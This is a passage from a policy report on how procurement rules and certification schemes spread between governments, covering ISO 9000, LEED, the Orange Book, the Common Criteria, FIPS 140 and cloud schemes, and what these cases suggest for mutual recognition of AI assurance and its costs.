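Researchers also could not repeat Shipan and Volden's study for AI purchasing rules soon. Its data contained about 500 adoptions. Statisticians often want at least ten adoptions for each influence they estimate, and the study's model had 17 influences, not counting the variables for individual years. A model of that size would need about 170 governments to adopt comparable rules, and the world has fewer than 200 countries. Researchers will probably have to study cities and agencies instead, or use simpler models.

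### Quality certificates and trade

The ISO 9000 standards, which include today's ISO 9001, describe how a company should manage quality. They are the older counterpart of ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, and have a similar system of outside audits and three-year certificates. They grew out of a British standard, and Europe's share of the certificates fell from 83 per cent in 1995 to 54 per cent by 2000.

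Guler, Guillén and Macpherson (2002), in *Global Competition, Institutions, and the Diffusion of Organizational Practices*, studied 85 countries from 1993 to 1998. They wanted to explain how many certificates each country's firms held, so they used a count model rather than an event-history model. They compared each country with itself over time, so lasting national differences, such as a tradition of engineering, could not explain the results.

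The study weighted other countries' certificates in two ways. The first measured direct trade. If Estmark traded only with Norland, its score would equal the number of certificates in Norland. If it divided its trade evenly among 100 countries, each would add one ten-thousandth of its certificates to the score. The second measured competition by comparing the mix of goods that countries imported and exported, regardless of their trading partners.

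Direct trade had a larger effect than competition. A 10 per cent rise in the trade score was associated with about 7 per cent more certificates the next year, against 1.4 per cent for the competition score. A 10 per cent rise in foreign investment, relative to the size of the economy, was associated with about 3.6 per cent more certificates. Guler and colleagues attribute this to multinational companies, many of which preferred certified suppliers. *Global Diffusion of ISO 9000 Certification Through Supply Chains* describes a sequence, based on anecdotal evidence, that would fit these figures. European firms sought certificates first and required them of suppliers abroad, and other firms in the suppliers' countries then sought certification too.

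The results for public buying are less secure. Guler and colleagues expected governments, as large customers, to spread certification, and several American agencies, including the Department of Defense and NASA, decided in the mid-1990s to accept ISO certification for their suppliers. A 10 per cent rise in government consumption as a share of the economy was associated with about 4.5 per cent more certificates. But government consumption includes spending on schools and hospitals, so it can rise without government buyers asking for more certificates. The effect was also not statistically significant when they used ordinary regression on the logarithm of the counts, while the effects of trade and foreign investment were significant. They attribute this to the method, which suits count data poorly.

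Trade also affected the spread of ISO 14001, an environmental management standard. In *Racing to the Bottom?*, Prakash and Potoski (2006) followed 108 countries over seven years and found that trade encouraged firms to adopt the standard if their country's main export markets had adopted it. Critics of globalisation had argued that countries competing for trade would weaken their environmental rules, but the effect of trade on standards depends on what the customers want.

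For AI, these results suggest that ISO/IEC 42001 certificates will spread mainly through business customers, including governments. They apply best to the many firms that build products on other companies' models, since those firms resemble the suppliers who sought ISO 9000 certificates. Gradual spread from customer to supplier and across borders describes frontier model developers less well, because there are only a few of them and they already sell directly to customers in many countries. All of these studies count companies' certificates, so they do not show that one government's purchasing rule led another government to write its own.

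### Certificates without changed practice

Certificate counts are weak evidence of what companies did, since ISO 9000, like ISO/IEC 42001, covers procedures and not products. Certification cost firms $187,000 on average in 1996, so it was not merely symbolic, but the studies that Guler and colleagues reviewed had mixed findings on its benefits. One found better information-gathering, supplier relations and overall quality, while others found no improvement in customer satisfaction, operating performance or foreign sales.

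Guler and colleagues' data contained a possible sign of decoupling, in which firms adopt a standard in form only. If certificates reflected serious work on quality, they should have spread faster in countries whose engineers published more on the subject, but the main model showed no such effect. Guler and colleagues suggest decoupling as one reason. The explanation may instead be statistical, since a country's expertise changes little in six years and the model ignores lasting differences between countries. The effect appeared when they used a method that accounted for those differences.

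Research on pollution offers more direct evidence because it measures results. Potoski and Prakash (2014), in *Global Private Regimes, Domestic Public Law*, found that the effect of ISO 14001 on pollution depended on how strict a country's own environmental regulations were, even though companies everywhere had signed up to the same text. The effect of an AI management certificate might vary in the same way, so a ministry that accepts one from abroad would need to know what the supplier's home regulator requires and whether anyone checks.

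### Green buildings in California

The certificate studies cannot isolate what happens when a government writes a standard into its purchasing rules. *Government Green Procurement Spillovers* (Simcoe and Toffel, 2014) comes much closer. It studies LEED, a building rating system run by the nonprofit US Green Building Council, which awards points for design features such as bike racks and the clean-up of contaminated land. Between 2001 and 2008, dozens of Californian cities adopted green-building policies, most of which required new municipal buildings to meet a standard, usually LEED. Simcoe and Toffel tested whether private developers in those cities then registered more LEED projects, though no rule required them to.

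The cities with such rules were larger, richer and greener than the rest, so comparing them directly would have been misleading. Simcoe and Toffel left out the four largest cities and seven that also imposed green rules on private builders. They then matched 26 adopting cities with 180 others of similar size and with a similar share of Toyota Priuses among registered cars, which they used as a measure of residents' concern for the environment.

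Each year under a purchasing rule was associated with about 2.1 extra private registrations, or roughly 30 per cent of the average total of 7.4 that the matched cities had reached by 2008. The cities' own registrations rose by 0.56 a year, so most of the additional green building was private. An earlier version of the study, which NBER's *Public Procurement and the Private Supply of Green Buildings* summarises, found that LEED spread nearly twice as fast in adopting cities, so the estimated effect depends a good deal on how the researchers set up the comparison.

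The 30 per cent estimate for adopting cities also lost statistical significance when Simcoe and Toffel compared each city with itself before and after its rule, perhaps because there were only 26 adopters. Eighty cities that bordered an adopter but had no such rule themselves gained about 0.15 private registrations a year, or 12 per cent of their average total, and this increase remained significant in the before-and-after comparison. The neighbours are also a fairer test, since a city that buys green buildings may favour green projects when it issues permits, while a neighbouring city has no particular reason to do so.

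Simcoe and Toffel think the rules worked by breaking a deadlock. Architects and contractors saw little point in training for LEED until developers asked for it, and developers were reluctant to build green while few people knew how. A city's guaranteed demand gave the professionals a reason to train. The number of accredited professionals rose by about 9 a year in adopting cities, compared with matched ones, and by 0.7 a year in neighbouring cities. The effect was no stronger in greener cities, which counts against the idea that the rules mainly publicised LEED. It was also no weaker in large cities, which counts against the idea that they mainly pushed down prices in small markets with little competition.

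To test whether the professionals caused the building, Simcoe and Toffel looked at purchasing rules in cities 25 to 50 miles away. Such rules should not affect local developers directly, but they increase the supply of trained architects within reach. More professionals led to more private registrations, and each private registration led to about three more accredited professionals. However, professionals in the neighbouring cities had begun to seek accreditation faster than those elsewhere before the rules took effect. Simcoe and Toffel suggest that they may have heard the rules being debated, but something else may have been raising demand.

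AI assurance faces a similar deadlock. Few people are qualified to audit a frontier developer, partly because few developers pay for such audits, and Brundage and colleagues expected government contracts to enlarge the market for auditors. But the Californian rules had three advantages. Governments paid for 26 per cent of American spending on maintenance and repair construction, certified buildings earned 3 to 5 per cent more rent, and LEED was just becoming the dominant standard. Simcoe and Toffel warn against applying their result where the government buys little, private adopters gain little directly, or the standard is already mature. AI assurance standards are young, which is encouraging, but government is a much smaller customer for most large AI developers than it was in construction, and it is unclear whether an audited model sells for a higher price.

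Californian cities also told builders which standard to learn, since about 90 per cent of their purchasing rules named LEED. The American memorandum on buying language models lists documents but names no testing standard or auditor's qualification, so new auditors have nothing specific to train for. A rule that specified a level on a published assurance scale would be closer to the Californian ones. It would also carry the risk, raised by Simcoe and Toffel, of locking a market into the wrong standard, especially one that companies wrote to head off stricter regulation.

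### Could governments have acted independently?

Volden, Ting and Carpenter (2008), in *A Formal Model of Learning and Policy Diffusion*, challenged much of the evidence that policies spread from one government to another. In their model, governments learn over time how well a policy works. In one version they learn only from their own experience, and in the other they also learn from each other's. The two versions give similar enough results that much of the accepted evidence for diffusion could have come from governments that did not learn from each other.

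This can happen in the event-history formula if a chatbot scandal hits several countries in one region and each responds with an audit rule. If the researcher has no variable for the scandal, the estimate of ρ will be high because neighbours adopted together. A baseline that varies by year would account for a worldwide scandal but not a regional one.

Adam (2016), in *Simulating policy diffusion through learning*, simulated 49 states on a grid, all of which started with the worse of two policies and could switch at each of ten steps. In one version the states relied on their own results, and in the other mainly on their neighbours'. Adam found that researchers who infer diffusion from clusters of adoption can report it when there was none. A better sign was volatility, where a state adopts a policy and later reverses it although the same politicians remain in power. In the simulation, this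 was characteristic of states that learned from one another.

Volatility is a useful clue that governments are learning from each other, but they also reverse themselves for other reasons. Colorado passed an AI law in 2024 and replaced it in 2026 under the same governor, after companies lobbied against it. Adam's simulation held electoral and ideological pressures constant, so it cannot show whether a state learned from its neighbours or gave in to industry lobbying.

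Some studies of earlier standards answer the objection better than others. Shipan and Volden controlled for the year and for many characteristics of each city, which accounts for national events and obvious local differences. They also found that a larger neighbour's influence faded within about two years, which a shared problem would not easily explain, since it would not normally disappear that quickly. But they could not rule out a campaign confined to one state. Guler and colleagues controlled for lasting differences between countries, so an alternative explanation would need a shock that affected countries in proportion to their trade with heavily certified partners. European rules requiring certificates from foreign suppliers could have been such a shock. In that case the certificates still spread from abroad, but through one powerful market rather than through countries copying each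 other.

The Californian study offers the best answer because it compares similar cities, checks what was happening before each rule, and uses distant rules that local developers had no reason to notice. Researchers could try something similar with the American memorandum on language models, which directs agencies to add the new terms to existing contracts before extending them. The end dates of contracts signed years ago have nothing to do with AI safety, so some suppliers will face the terms earlier than others for reasons unrelated to their own conduct. If the early group began to publish more test results, or offer them to foreign buyers, before the late group did, the purchasing rule would be the likely cause. The comparison would be weaker if many agencies added the terms ahead of time, which the memorandum also encourages.

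## Case histories of security certification driven by government purchasing

The statistical studies counted laws and certificates, so they show little about whether one government accepted evidence that a supplier had produced for another government. Security certification offers better evidence, because governments have required it when buying computers, encryption and, more recently, cloud services, and some have agreed to rely on each other's checks.

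### The Orange Book and its European rival

By 1970 the US Air Force wanted computers that could hold classified files while people without security clearance used the same machine. The Defense Department first paid contractors to develop such systems. In the late 1970s it decided instead to publish criteria and evaluate the products that computer companies were already selling. In August 1983 it published the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, better known as the Orange Book after the colour of its cover.

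Evaluators placed each product in a class, from D (minimal protection) through C1, C2, B1, B2 and B3 to A1. A C2 system had to let users control who could open their files and had to log users' actions. From B1 upwards, the system also had to attach labels such as "Secret" to data and keep the data from anyone with a lower clearance. At A1, the maker had to verify the design mathematically.

*The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) describes what happened next. Lipner reviewed drafts of the criteria and worked on computer security for vendors, so the account is probably more sympathetic to vendors than an official history would be. Companies found that the evaluators, who worked for a centre inside the National Security Agency (NSA), read the criteria more strictly than expected. A draft of the criteria had named IBM's RACF as a likely C2 product, but in 1984 RACF earned only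 C1, apparently because it did not stop new files from containing data left over from deleted ones. Evaluators also began to demand detailed design documents for C2 and B1 products. Vendors wrote these to satisfy the evaluators and did not use them to guide their programmers, which is decoupling in Meyer and Rowan's sense.

Officials had expected companies to start at C2 and work their way up. Government demand made C2 normal but did not create a market for high-security products. By Lipner's count, the centre completed 76 evaluations between 1984 and 1998, and only 15 were at B2 or above. Digital Equipment cancelled its high-security product in 1990 because too few customers wanted it. A 1987 policy, promoted with the slogan "C2 by '92", required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems. Evaluations peaked at 17 in 1994, and most major vendors put their ordinary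 operating systems through C2.

The centre accepted products only from American vendors, so other countries set up their own schemes. France, Germany, the Netherlands and Britain combined their criteria into the Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria (ITSEC), published in 1990 and revised in 1991. ITSEC plainly drew on the American text, because it included predefined sets of security functions, F-C1 to F-B3, that corresponded to Orange Book classes. But where the Orange Book had combined a product's features and the depth of checking in one class, ITSEC graded the checking separately, from E0 to E6.

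A company that wanted to sell to governments on both sides of the Atlantic now needed two evaluations. The Europeans had copied American ideas, but they had a practical reason to run a separate scheme because the Americans had decided to exclude foreign vendors from theirs.

### One set of criteria and seven levels

Talks on a joint scheme began in the early 1990s. Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Britain and the United States wrote the Common Criteria, which became an international standard, ISO/IEC 15408, in 1999. Like ITSEC, the Common Criteria separated a product's security features from the checking of those features. It defined seven Evaluation Assurance Levels (EALs). The table summarises the levels, using *Information Assurance* (2006), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, and adds the rough equivalents in the older schemes.

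| Level | What the evaluation involves | ITSEC | Orange Book |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Independent tests against a specification, and a check of the user guidance | None | None |
| EAL2 | Examination of the product's structure, for low to moderate assurance | E1 | C1 |
| EAL3 | Confirmation of some of the vendor's own tests, and evidence that the vendor looked for obvious vulnerabilities | E2 | C2 |
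| EAL4 | Examination of the design, and an independent search for obvious vulnerabilities | E3 | B1 |
| EAL5 | Rigorous development; the product must resist moderately capable attackers | E4 | B2 |
| EAL6 | Specialised products for high-risk situations; the product must resist highly capable attackers | E5 | B3 |
| EAL7 | Formal design, and independent confirmation of all the vendor's test results | E6 | A1 |

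A higher level means that evaluators checked more thoroughly, not that the product is more secure. The vendor writes a security target, which lists the functions to be checked. A buyer can instead publish a protection profile, which sets the requirements for a whole category of products, such as firewalls. Vendors did not have to use one, however, and GAO noted that a vendor could remove a feature from the evaluation after the laboratory found a flaw in it. Two firewalls with EAL4 certificates might therefore have had quite different functions checked.

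### How governments accepted each other's certificates

In October 1998 the United States, Canada, France, Germany and Britain agreed to accept each other's security certificates up to EAL4. The NSA did the extra testing for anything above that level. A government that wanted to issue certificates had to let existing members observe its certification body at work. Others could join just to accept certificates, as 13 of the 22 members in February 2006 had done. A country with no testers, like Osterland, could rely on Norland's laboratories under such an arrangement.

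A purchasing rule gave the certificates commercial value. From July 2002, American agencies could buy commercial security products for national security systems only if an approved scheme had evaluated them, and a certificate from another member country counted. The American list of evaluated products grew from about 20 in January 2002 to 127 in February 2006, with another 142 under evaluation. The timing of this growth fits the rule well, although GAO had no comparison group and demand from other countries was also growing.

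Evaluation was slow and fairly expensive. A leaked American diplomatic cable (WikiLeaks, 2008) cites congressional auditors' figures showing that an evaluation took 4 to 24 months and cost $80,000 to $350,000. Laboratories told GAO that vendors needed about six months on average to prepare the documents. Of the 18 agencies that had bought evaluated products, ten complained that the listed versions were out of date, and seven said that products they needed were not on the list.

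It was much harder to find out whether the process made products safer. American officials told GAO that an evaluation led to an average of two or three fixes. But nobody had collected data on the flaws, partly because laboratories had signed nondisclosure agreements with vendors. Fifteen of the 18 agencies reported benefits, most often that the list helped them choose between products, which is little evidence that the products were more secure.

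### Why recognition became narrower

By 2005 some members doubted that the evaluations were worth the effort. Independent researchers had been finding flaws in commercial software since the late 1990s, and according to Lipner, evaluated products fared no better under attack than unevaluated ones. Detailed evaluations were also hard to reproduce, because two laboratories could reach different judgments from the same design documents.

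In September 2012 the CCRA Management Committee agreed that governments, vendors and laboratories would write "collaborative" protection profiles together, hoping to make evaluation results repeatable and comparable. The committee's *CCRA Vision Statement* (2012) records that every country supported the idea, but two objected to a plan to recognise certificates not based on these profiles only up to EAL2.

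The plan took effect on 8 September 2014, according to *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, a notice from BSI, Germany's cybersecurity agency. Members now recognise certificates that follow a collaborative profile, and any others only up to EAL2. Certificates from before that date remained valid. The American scheme went further that year. It stopped evaluating whole operating systems, which had been the Orange Book's main purpose, because the security benefit did not justify the cost. It now tests specified functions instead.

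Common Criteria kept gaining members as the agreement between its governments narrowed. Lipner counted 26 member countries, 17 of which carried out evaluations, and Common Criteria's *News and Events* announced that Cyprus had joined in August 2025. Britain, a founding member, stopped issuing certificates in 2019 and now only accepts them. The governments narrowed the agreement without falling out, limiting it to tests that different laboratories could repeat with the same result. Norland and Estmark would face the same difficulty with repeatability if they tried to agree on how many attempts to allow an attacker.

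### Europe's separate scheme on shared criteria

Some European governments wanted to keep the higher levels. Their own recognition agreement, SOG-IS, already covered certificates above EAL4 for smart cards and for devices such as payment terminals. European companies make many of the chips in bank cards and passports, so these governments had a commercial reason, as well as a security one, to keep a demanding certificate.

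The European Union has turned that agreement into law. According to *EUCC Certification Scheme*, a page from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, 17 member states already used the SOG-IS framework. The new scheme is voluntary for suppliers and has two assurance levels, "substantial" and "high", based on how capable an attacker the product must withstand. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) bars companies from assessing their own products and normally limits certificates to five years. Bodies that issue "high" certificates must have other certification bodies inspect them at least every five years.

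*One year of EUCC*, a post by the testing company atsec, reports that national schemes could no longer issue new certificates from the start of March 2026. EU governments have now moved from mutual recognition to full harmonisation, with one scheme and one kind of certificate.

A country outside the Union that wants its certificates recognised needs a formal agreement, and the regulation contains an unusually clear list of conditions for one:

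- a public authority that is independent of the bodies it supervises and can investigate and punish them;
- an independent body to accredit laboratories and certifiers, using equivalent standards;
- professional evaluation under the same international standards;
- procedures for reporting and handling newly found vulnerabilities, and for complaints;
- cooperation with EU bodies, including notice when a certificate may no longer be justified.

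For the "high" level, the country also needs a public certification authority and must take part in inspections equivalent to the European ones. These conditions concern institutions more than technology, so a government that used the same tests would still fail them if nobody supervised its certifiers.

The Commission intends such agreements to replace existing ones, though member states may continue their current arrangements for a limited time. This makes the European members' place in the worldwide arrangement less certain. The EU and the United States promised in August 2025 to negotiate mutual recognition on cybersecurity. Ten months later the industry association DIGITALEUROPE was still calling for a work programme. Its paper *A practical path to EU-US cybersecurity mutual recognition* (2026) suggests that each side start by accepting the other's test results for a few defined product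 categories.

### China's certificate for government purchases

China adopted the text of the Common Criteria as a national standard in 2001 but has never joined the recognition arrangement. It had also required security products to get approval from the police ministry before sale since 1997, according to Covington's *3 Ways Cybersecurity Law in China Is About to Change* (2016).

In 2008 China planned to require an additional certificate for many security products from May 2009. American officials objected that the testing would take too long. According to a leaked cable, a Chinese official replied that products above a certain level would need a source code review, as they did under the Common Criteria above EAL4. The comparison omitted a difference in who would see the code. A vendor seeking a Common Criteria certificate could choose among laboratories in several countries, while the Chinese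 rules required it to disclose trade secrets to a government panel in China. Foreign companies feared that their Chinese competitors would obtain those secrets.

After these complaints, China limited the requirement to public procurement, the legal news service Out-Law reported in 2009. The narrower requirement took effect in May 2010. Milton writes in *China Business Review* that the certificate is compulsory for products that state agencies use and voluntary for others.

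The retreat made China's rule more like the American one, which also covered only certain government purchases. The case shows why a government might prefer a purchasing requirement to a general regulation. World Trade Organization rules on technical barriers do not cover governments' purchasing specifications, and China has not joined the separate agreement on public procurement. A country can therefore require local testing of the AI it buys with much less risk of a trade dispute than if it required the same testing for all AI on sale.

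Encryption products also needed a separate certificate that reportedly only Chinese-owned companies could get in practice, according to *Regulation on Commercial Encryption*, a database entry from the Brussels trade policy institute ECIPE. China's 2020 cryptography law promises foreign-invested companies equal treatment.

### Cryptographic modules and FIPS 140

Encryption is easier to test than most security functions because a cipher has one correct output for each input and key. In 1994 NIST issued FIPS 140-1, a federal standard for cryptographic modules, which are the chips, devices or software that do the encrypting. The standard has four levels, from level 1, where the module can be software on an ordinary computer, to level 4, where it must detect a wide range of physical attacks and erase its keys.

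NIST and Canada's signals intelligence agency set up a joint programme in 1995 to validate cryptographic modules. Accredited private laboratories, some outside North America, test the modules, and the two governments review the results and issue one certificate. This goes beyond mutual recognition, in which each government accepts the other's separate decisions. American agencies must use validated modules when they encrypt sensitive information. The 2002 rule for national security systems also required validation for any cryptography in the security products it covered.

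In 2006 the international standards bodies published ISO/IEC 19790, which drew heavily on FIPS 140-2, the second version of the American standard. They revised it in 2012, and in 2019 NIST issued FIPS 140-3, which adopts the ISO standard instead of setting out its own requirements. Japan and South Korea also validate modules against national versions of the ISO standard, and China published a similar standard in 2014.

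These governments still don't routinely accept each other's certificates, partly because the ISO standard lets each national authority choose the approved ciphers. The United States approves ciphers such as AES, South Korea approves ciphers designed in Korea, such as ARIA, and China requires its own SM series. A company could build one tamper-resistant chip that met the physical requirements in all these countries and still have to add different ciphers and pay for separate validations.

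The case of Dual_EC_DRBG gave governments outside the United States good reason to care who writes a shared cryptographic standard. In 2006 NIST approved this method of generating random numbers, which the NSA had promoted. Researchers soon showed that whoever chose its constants could have built in a way to predict its output, and documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 strengthened the suspicion that the NSA had done so. NIST advised against using it that year and removed it from its recommendations in 2014. An ISO standard had also included the method, so harmonisation had helped to spread it.

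The programme has better evidence of its usefulness than the Common Criteria had in 2006. In NIST's early figures, laboratories found security flaws in almost half of the first 164 modules they tested, and documentation errors in nearly all of them. Vendors fixed these before the modules received certificates. Independent testing therefore caught problems the vendors had missed, though the figures do not show how many flaws remained.

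The main drawback has been delay. Government reviewers could not keep up with the laboratories, and in recent years many vendors have waited more than a year for a certificate after testing finished. Each certificate also covers a particular version, so a vendor that repairs a flaw must have the change reviewed. In the meantime, an agency may have to choose between a validated module with a known weakness and a repaired one without a valid certificate.

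### Cloud services and the dispute over sovereignty

A cloud service keeps changing while it runs, so assessors mostly audit its operator's practices, such as who can log in and how quickly staff install security updates. Four governments built schemes for these audits.

The United States created FedRAMP in 2011 because agencies were separately reviewing the same cloud services. The programme sets standard security requirements, drawn from a NIST catalogue, for low, moderate and high-impact systems. An independent assessor checks the service, and other agencies can then reuse the first agency's authorisation. FedRAMP therefore dealt with fragmentation inside one government. In 2024, agencies and providers gave congressional auditors estimates that put the cost of an authorisation between tens of thousands and millions of dollars.

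Germany's cybersecurity agency published its C5 catalogue in 2016, drawing on the ISO/IEC 27001 family of security standards, among others. Auditors assess cloud providers against the catalogue and issue a report, as in a financial audit. Providers must disclose where they keep data and which countries' authorities could demand it, but foreign ownership does not disqualify them. Amazon's cloud business obtained a C5 report the same year.

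France's SecNumCloud, also from 2016, began with a similar set of technical requirements. The 2022 version added protection against foreign law. The provider must have its head office in the EU, and non-European shareholders may hold no more than 24 per cent individually or 39 per cent together. American cloud companies cannot qualify, so some license their technology to French-controlled ventures such as S3NS, which Thales set up with Google.

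Japan started ISMAP in 2020, after officials had studied FedRAMP and other foreign schemes. Ministries are in principle expected to choose cloud services from its register. Its requirements come mainly from ISO standards, with additions from NIST's catalogue and Japan's own rules for government systems. In 2022 Japan added a lighter procedure for low-risk software because the full one was too burdensome for many providers. This is one of the clearer cases of learning in this field, because Japanese officials could draw on eight years of American experience and then adjusted their own scheme when problems appeared.

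These schemes overlap, and a provider can reuse many of the same records for all of them, but none of the four governments accepts another's approval in place of its own. France and Germany came closest in 2016, when their agencies launched ESCloud, a joint label for services that met either country's requirements, but it never replaced the national schemes.

The EU then tried to write one scheme for all member states. ENISA published a first draft in December 2020. Later drafts, which France supported, would have required providers certified at the highest level to have their headquarters in Europe and be immune from foreign law. One motive was the CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law that can compel American companies to hand over data they hold abroad. The Netherlands, Ireland and several other member states objected that these requirements would exclude the largest providers, and American companies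 lobbied against them. A draft in March 2024 dropped the requirements, and several large European companies opposed the change. Five years after the first draft, the Commission had still not adopted a scheme.

### Why some agreements lasted and others failed

The table compares the cases on four conditions that might explain why governments accepted foreign evidence in some and refused it in others.

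| Case | Trust between governments | Test methods | Security interests | Industrial policy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Criteria arrangement | Members observe each other's certifiers | Repeatable for basic checks, less so for design reviews | Governments keep the most sensitive testing to themselves | Modest, though Europe's chip industry wanted high levels | Mutual recognition, narrowed in 2014 |
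| China's procurement certificate | Little | Similar published criteria, Chinese laboratories | Access to source code | Strong suspicion of favouritism | No recognition |
| FIPS 140 | Very close between the United States and Canada | Precise for ciphers | Each country chooses its own ciphers | Support for domestic ciphers in some countries | One certificate for two countries, copied text elsewhere |
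| Cloud schemes | Close, especially within the EU | Audits of how a provider operates | Foreign access to data | Strong in France | Similar criteria, separate approvals |

France and Germany provide the most useful comparison. For two decades their agencies have accepted each other's smart card certificates, including high-level ones, so they trust each other's testers. They failed to agree on cloud services because they disagreed about whether American ownership was a risk, a question laboratory tests cannot settle. Recognition seems to require trust between testers and a stable method, but these are not enough when a government objects to the supplier's nationality.

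It is hard to tell whether such an objection is meant to protect security or domestic industry. The French ownership caps protect both data from foreign courts and French providers from their biggest competitors. One test is whether the government still objects when a supplier removes the security risk another way, for instance by letting customers hold the only encryption keys.

Excluding foreign suppliers can also backfire. The Orange Book centre's rule excluding them helped push Europe into a rival scheme. GSA's October clause, which sets conditions on origin and foreign control, could lead governments with their own AI developers to respond in a similar way.

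For AI, the technical part of an agreement is further along than the institutional part. The network of AI safety institutes has begun to agree on evaluation practices, but it has nothing like the European list of conditions or the inspections that certifiers carry out on each other.

### What carries over to AI

This section covers only a handful of well-documented cases. Schemes that failed early and left few records would be missing, which probably makes agreement look easier than it is. The United States, as a large buyer, also shaped almost all of these cases, so they are weak evidence of how recognition would develop among smaller governments. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) draws lessons from nanotechnology, environmental data, telecommunications and the web. It too stresses early agreement on definitions and measurement, and verification as a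 way to build trust, so those two points do not depend on the choice of security cases.

The pace of change is a bigger problem. A bank card's chip may stay in use for years, so a year-long evaluation is tolerable. An AI developer may replace its leading model within months, and can change a filter or a system prompt in an afternoon. If an evaluation took 24 months, the slow end of the old American range, few customers would still be buying the model when it was certified.

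The American Common Criteria scheme let vendors submit only the changes in a new version, and ENISA lists a December 2025 amendment that covers series of related products and continuing assurance after changes. ENISA's guidelines separate minor changes from major ones. That distinction works for a chip because engineers can usually say which functions a change affects. A small amount of extra training can alter a language model's behaviour in ways its developer did not intend, so certifying that a change is minor is much harder.

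FedRAMP is a more promising precedent because it is designed for services that change. Providers submit vulnerability scans every month and have an independent assessment every year. An AI purchasing rule could likewise combine a yearly audit of the developer with automated tests of each new version before agencies use it. The automated tests would be easiest for governments to share, if they could keep the questions secret from developers. Governments would still need to agree on which failures should stop a purchase.

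## Estimates of what divergent requirements cost

A supplier whose certificate is recognized in only one country has to pay to be certified again in the next, as vendors did when the Orange Book and its European counterpart were both in use. The added cost depends on why the second government rejected the first certificate.

A second government's requirements are duplicates when it wants evidence the supplier already has but insists on a fresh submission or a repeat of the same test. They are different when the existing evidence does not cover them, so the supplier needs a new test of the same product. They conflict when no single product can satisfy both governments.

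The OECD's *Trade-Related International Regulatory Co-operation* (2016) gives the example of a test that squeezes toys made for children under three. The European Union uses a force of 110 newtons, and Australia and Japan use 114. The United States uses 89 for the youngest children and 111.3 for toddlers, and Canada requires no such test. These rules do not conflict, because a toy that survives 114 newtons would pass everywhere. But they do differ, because a toy that passes at 110 newtons might fail at 114. If American officials told a company to repeat a test that its toy had already passed in Japan, the requirement would be duplicative.

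*Regionalism in Standards* (Chen and Mattoo, 2004), a study of trade agreements, mentions two-prong and three-prong electrical plugs as conflicting products that higher quality cannot reconcile.

Real conflicts between AI rules are harder to find than people in the field sometimes suggest. *Who Governs the Machine* (2026), a paper on managing AI systems across borders, rates China's rule that companies must file details of their algorithms as directly incompatible with European and American trade secret protection. But trade secret law mainly stops other people from taking a company's secrets, and a company is normally free to disclose its own. Unless the secrets belong to someone else, the filing rule looks more like a commercial risk than a legal contradiction.

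### A simple cost model

Suppose a supplier sells the same AI system to several governments. Its total cost of providing evidence is roughly:

cost = F[1 + (n − 1)(1 − r)] + na

A supplier selling to n government buyers pays F for one full evaluation. For each further buyer, it can reuse a share r of the evidence and pays for the rest of the evaluation. It also pays a paperwork cost, a, for each buyer.

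In an invented example, a full evaluation costs $4 million and a supplier has five buyers, each requiring $0.2 million of paperwork. If every buyer accepts the first evaluation, the supplier pays $5 million. If it can reuse three-quarters of the evidence for each later buyer, it pays $9 million, and if it can reuse none, it pays $21 million. Each buyer after the first adds $0.2 million, $1.2 million or $4.2 million, respectively. Abolishing the paperwork would save only $1 million, whereas raising reuse from nothing to three-quarters would save $12 million.

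Governments can raise r by recognising each other's results or by harmonising their requirements so that one evaluation satisfies all of them. Harmonisation may also raise F if governments settle on the strictest version. If a common evaluation cost $6 million instead of $4 million, a supplier with five buyers would pay $7 million instead of $9 million. A supplier with one buyer would pay $6.2 million instead of $4.2 million and gain nothing from harmonisation.

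Mutual recognition can also have a limited effect on costs, because it removes duplicate testing but leaves different requirements in place. NIST's *Mutual Recognition Agreements for Conformity Assessment of Telecommunications Equipment* describes agreements under which governments recognise each other's laboratories and certifiers and accept their results. The European Union and Japan have such an agreement, so an approved body can test equipment for both markets. But EBC's *Establishing common technical standards and certification procedures* reports that European manufacturers still pay for two tests and two certificates because the technical standards differ slightly. The EBC represents European companies in Japan and wants the rules changed, but its complaint is plausible.

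Conflicting requirements add a cost that the formula leaves out. If four of the five buyers can share one version of the system but the fifth needs another, the supplier has to build and maintain a second version, and evaluate it from scratch if evidence about the first does not apply. With three-quarters reuse among the first four buyers, the bill rises from $9 million to $12 million, excluding the cost of building the second version. The supplier pays again whenever it updates both versions. Grossman, McCalman and Staiger (2020), who model how firms design products for several countries, assume that these fixed costs grow with the difference between versions. That fits AI well, since a new system prompt costs little and a separately trained model costs a great deal.

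The formula also assumes that the supplier sells to everyone. In Chen and Mattoo's model, a firm pays a fixed cost for each distinct standard and enters a market only if it expects to earn that cost back. Suppose a company would earn $1 million from each of five governments before paying for a $4 million evaluation. If each government requires its own evaluation, the company bids for none of the contracts. If one evaluation serves all five, the company bids for all of them and expects to keep $1 million after paying for the evaluation. Divergent requirements would therefore cost the governments a bidder, a loss that records of compliance spending would not include.

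A lower cost is not always better for the public. The OECD paper defines a country's net benefit from a rule as its domestic benefit minus the trade costs that arise because other countries' rules differ. A government whose citizens face a particular danger may be right to require a test that no other government does. According to the OECD paper, stricter checks also make sense for products that could do more damage, even though they raise suppliers' costs. Repeating a test with the same method and pass mark is hardest to justify, though a government that distrusts the first laboratory may still learn something from it.

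### Harmonisation and recognition in goods trade

Economists have much better data on toys and machinery than on AI. Chen and Mattoo studied trade among 42 countries by industry from 1986 to 2001, using about 4.16 million observations. They recorded when each European harmonisation directive and each mutual recognition agreement on testing took effect, and estimated how trade changed, controlling for yearly conditions in each exporting and importing industry and for lasting ties between each pair of countries.

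They separated recognition agreements by their rules of origin, which determine where a product counts as having been made. Under a restrictive rule, only goods from member countries benefit, and goods from other countries must still meet each member's requirements separately. The table shows their coefficients as percentage changes in trade.

| Agreement | Trade between members | Imports from outside rich countries | Imports from outside developing countries |
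|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonisation, per directive | 35% higher | 34% higher | 15% lower |
| Recognition, restrictive rules of origin | About ten times as high | 28% lower | 40% lower |
| Recognition, open to all | 94% higher | 128% higher | 186% higher |

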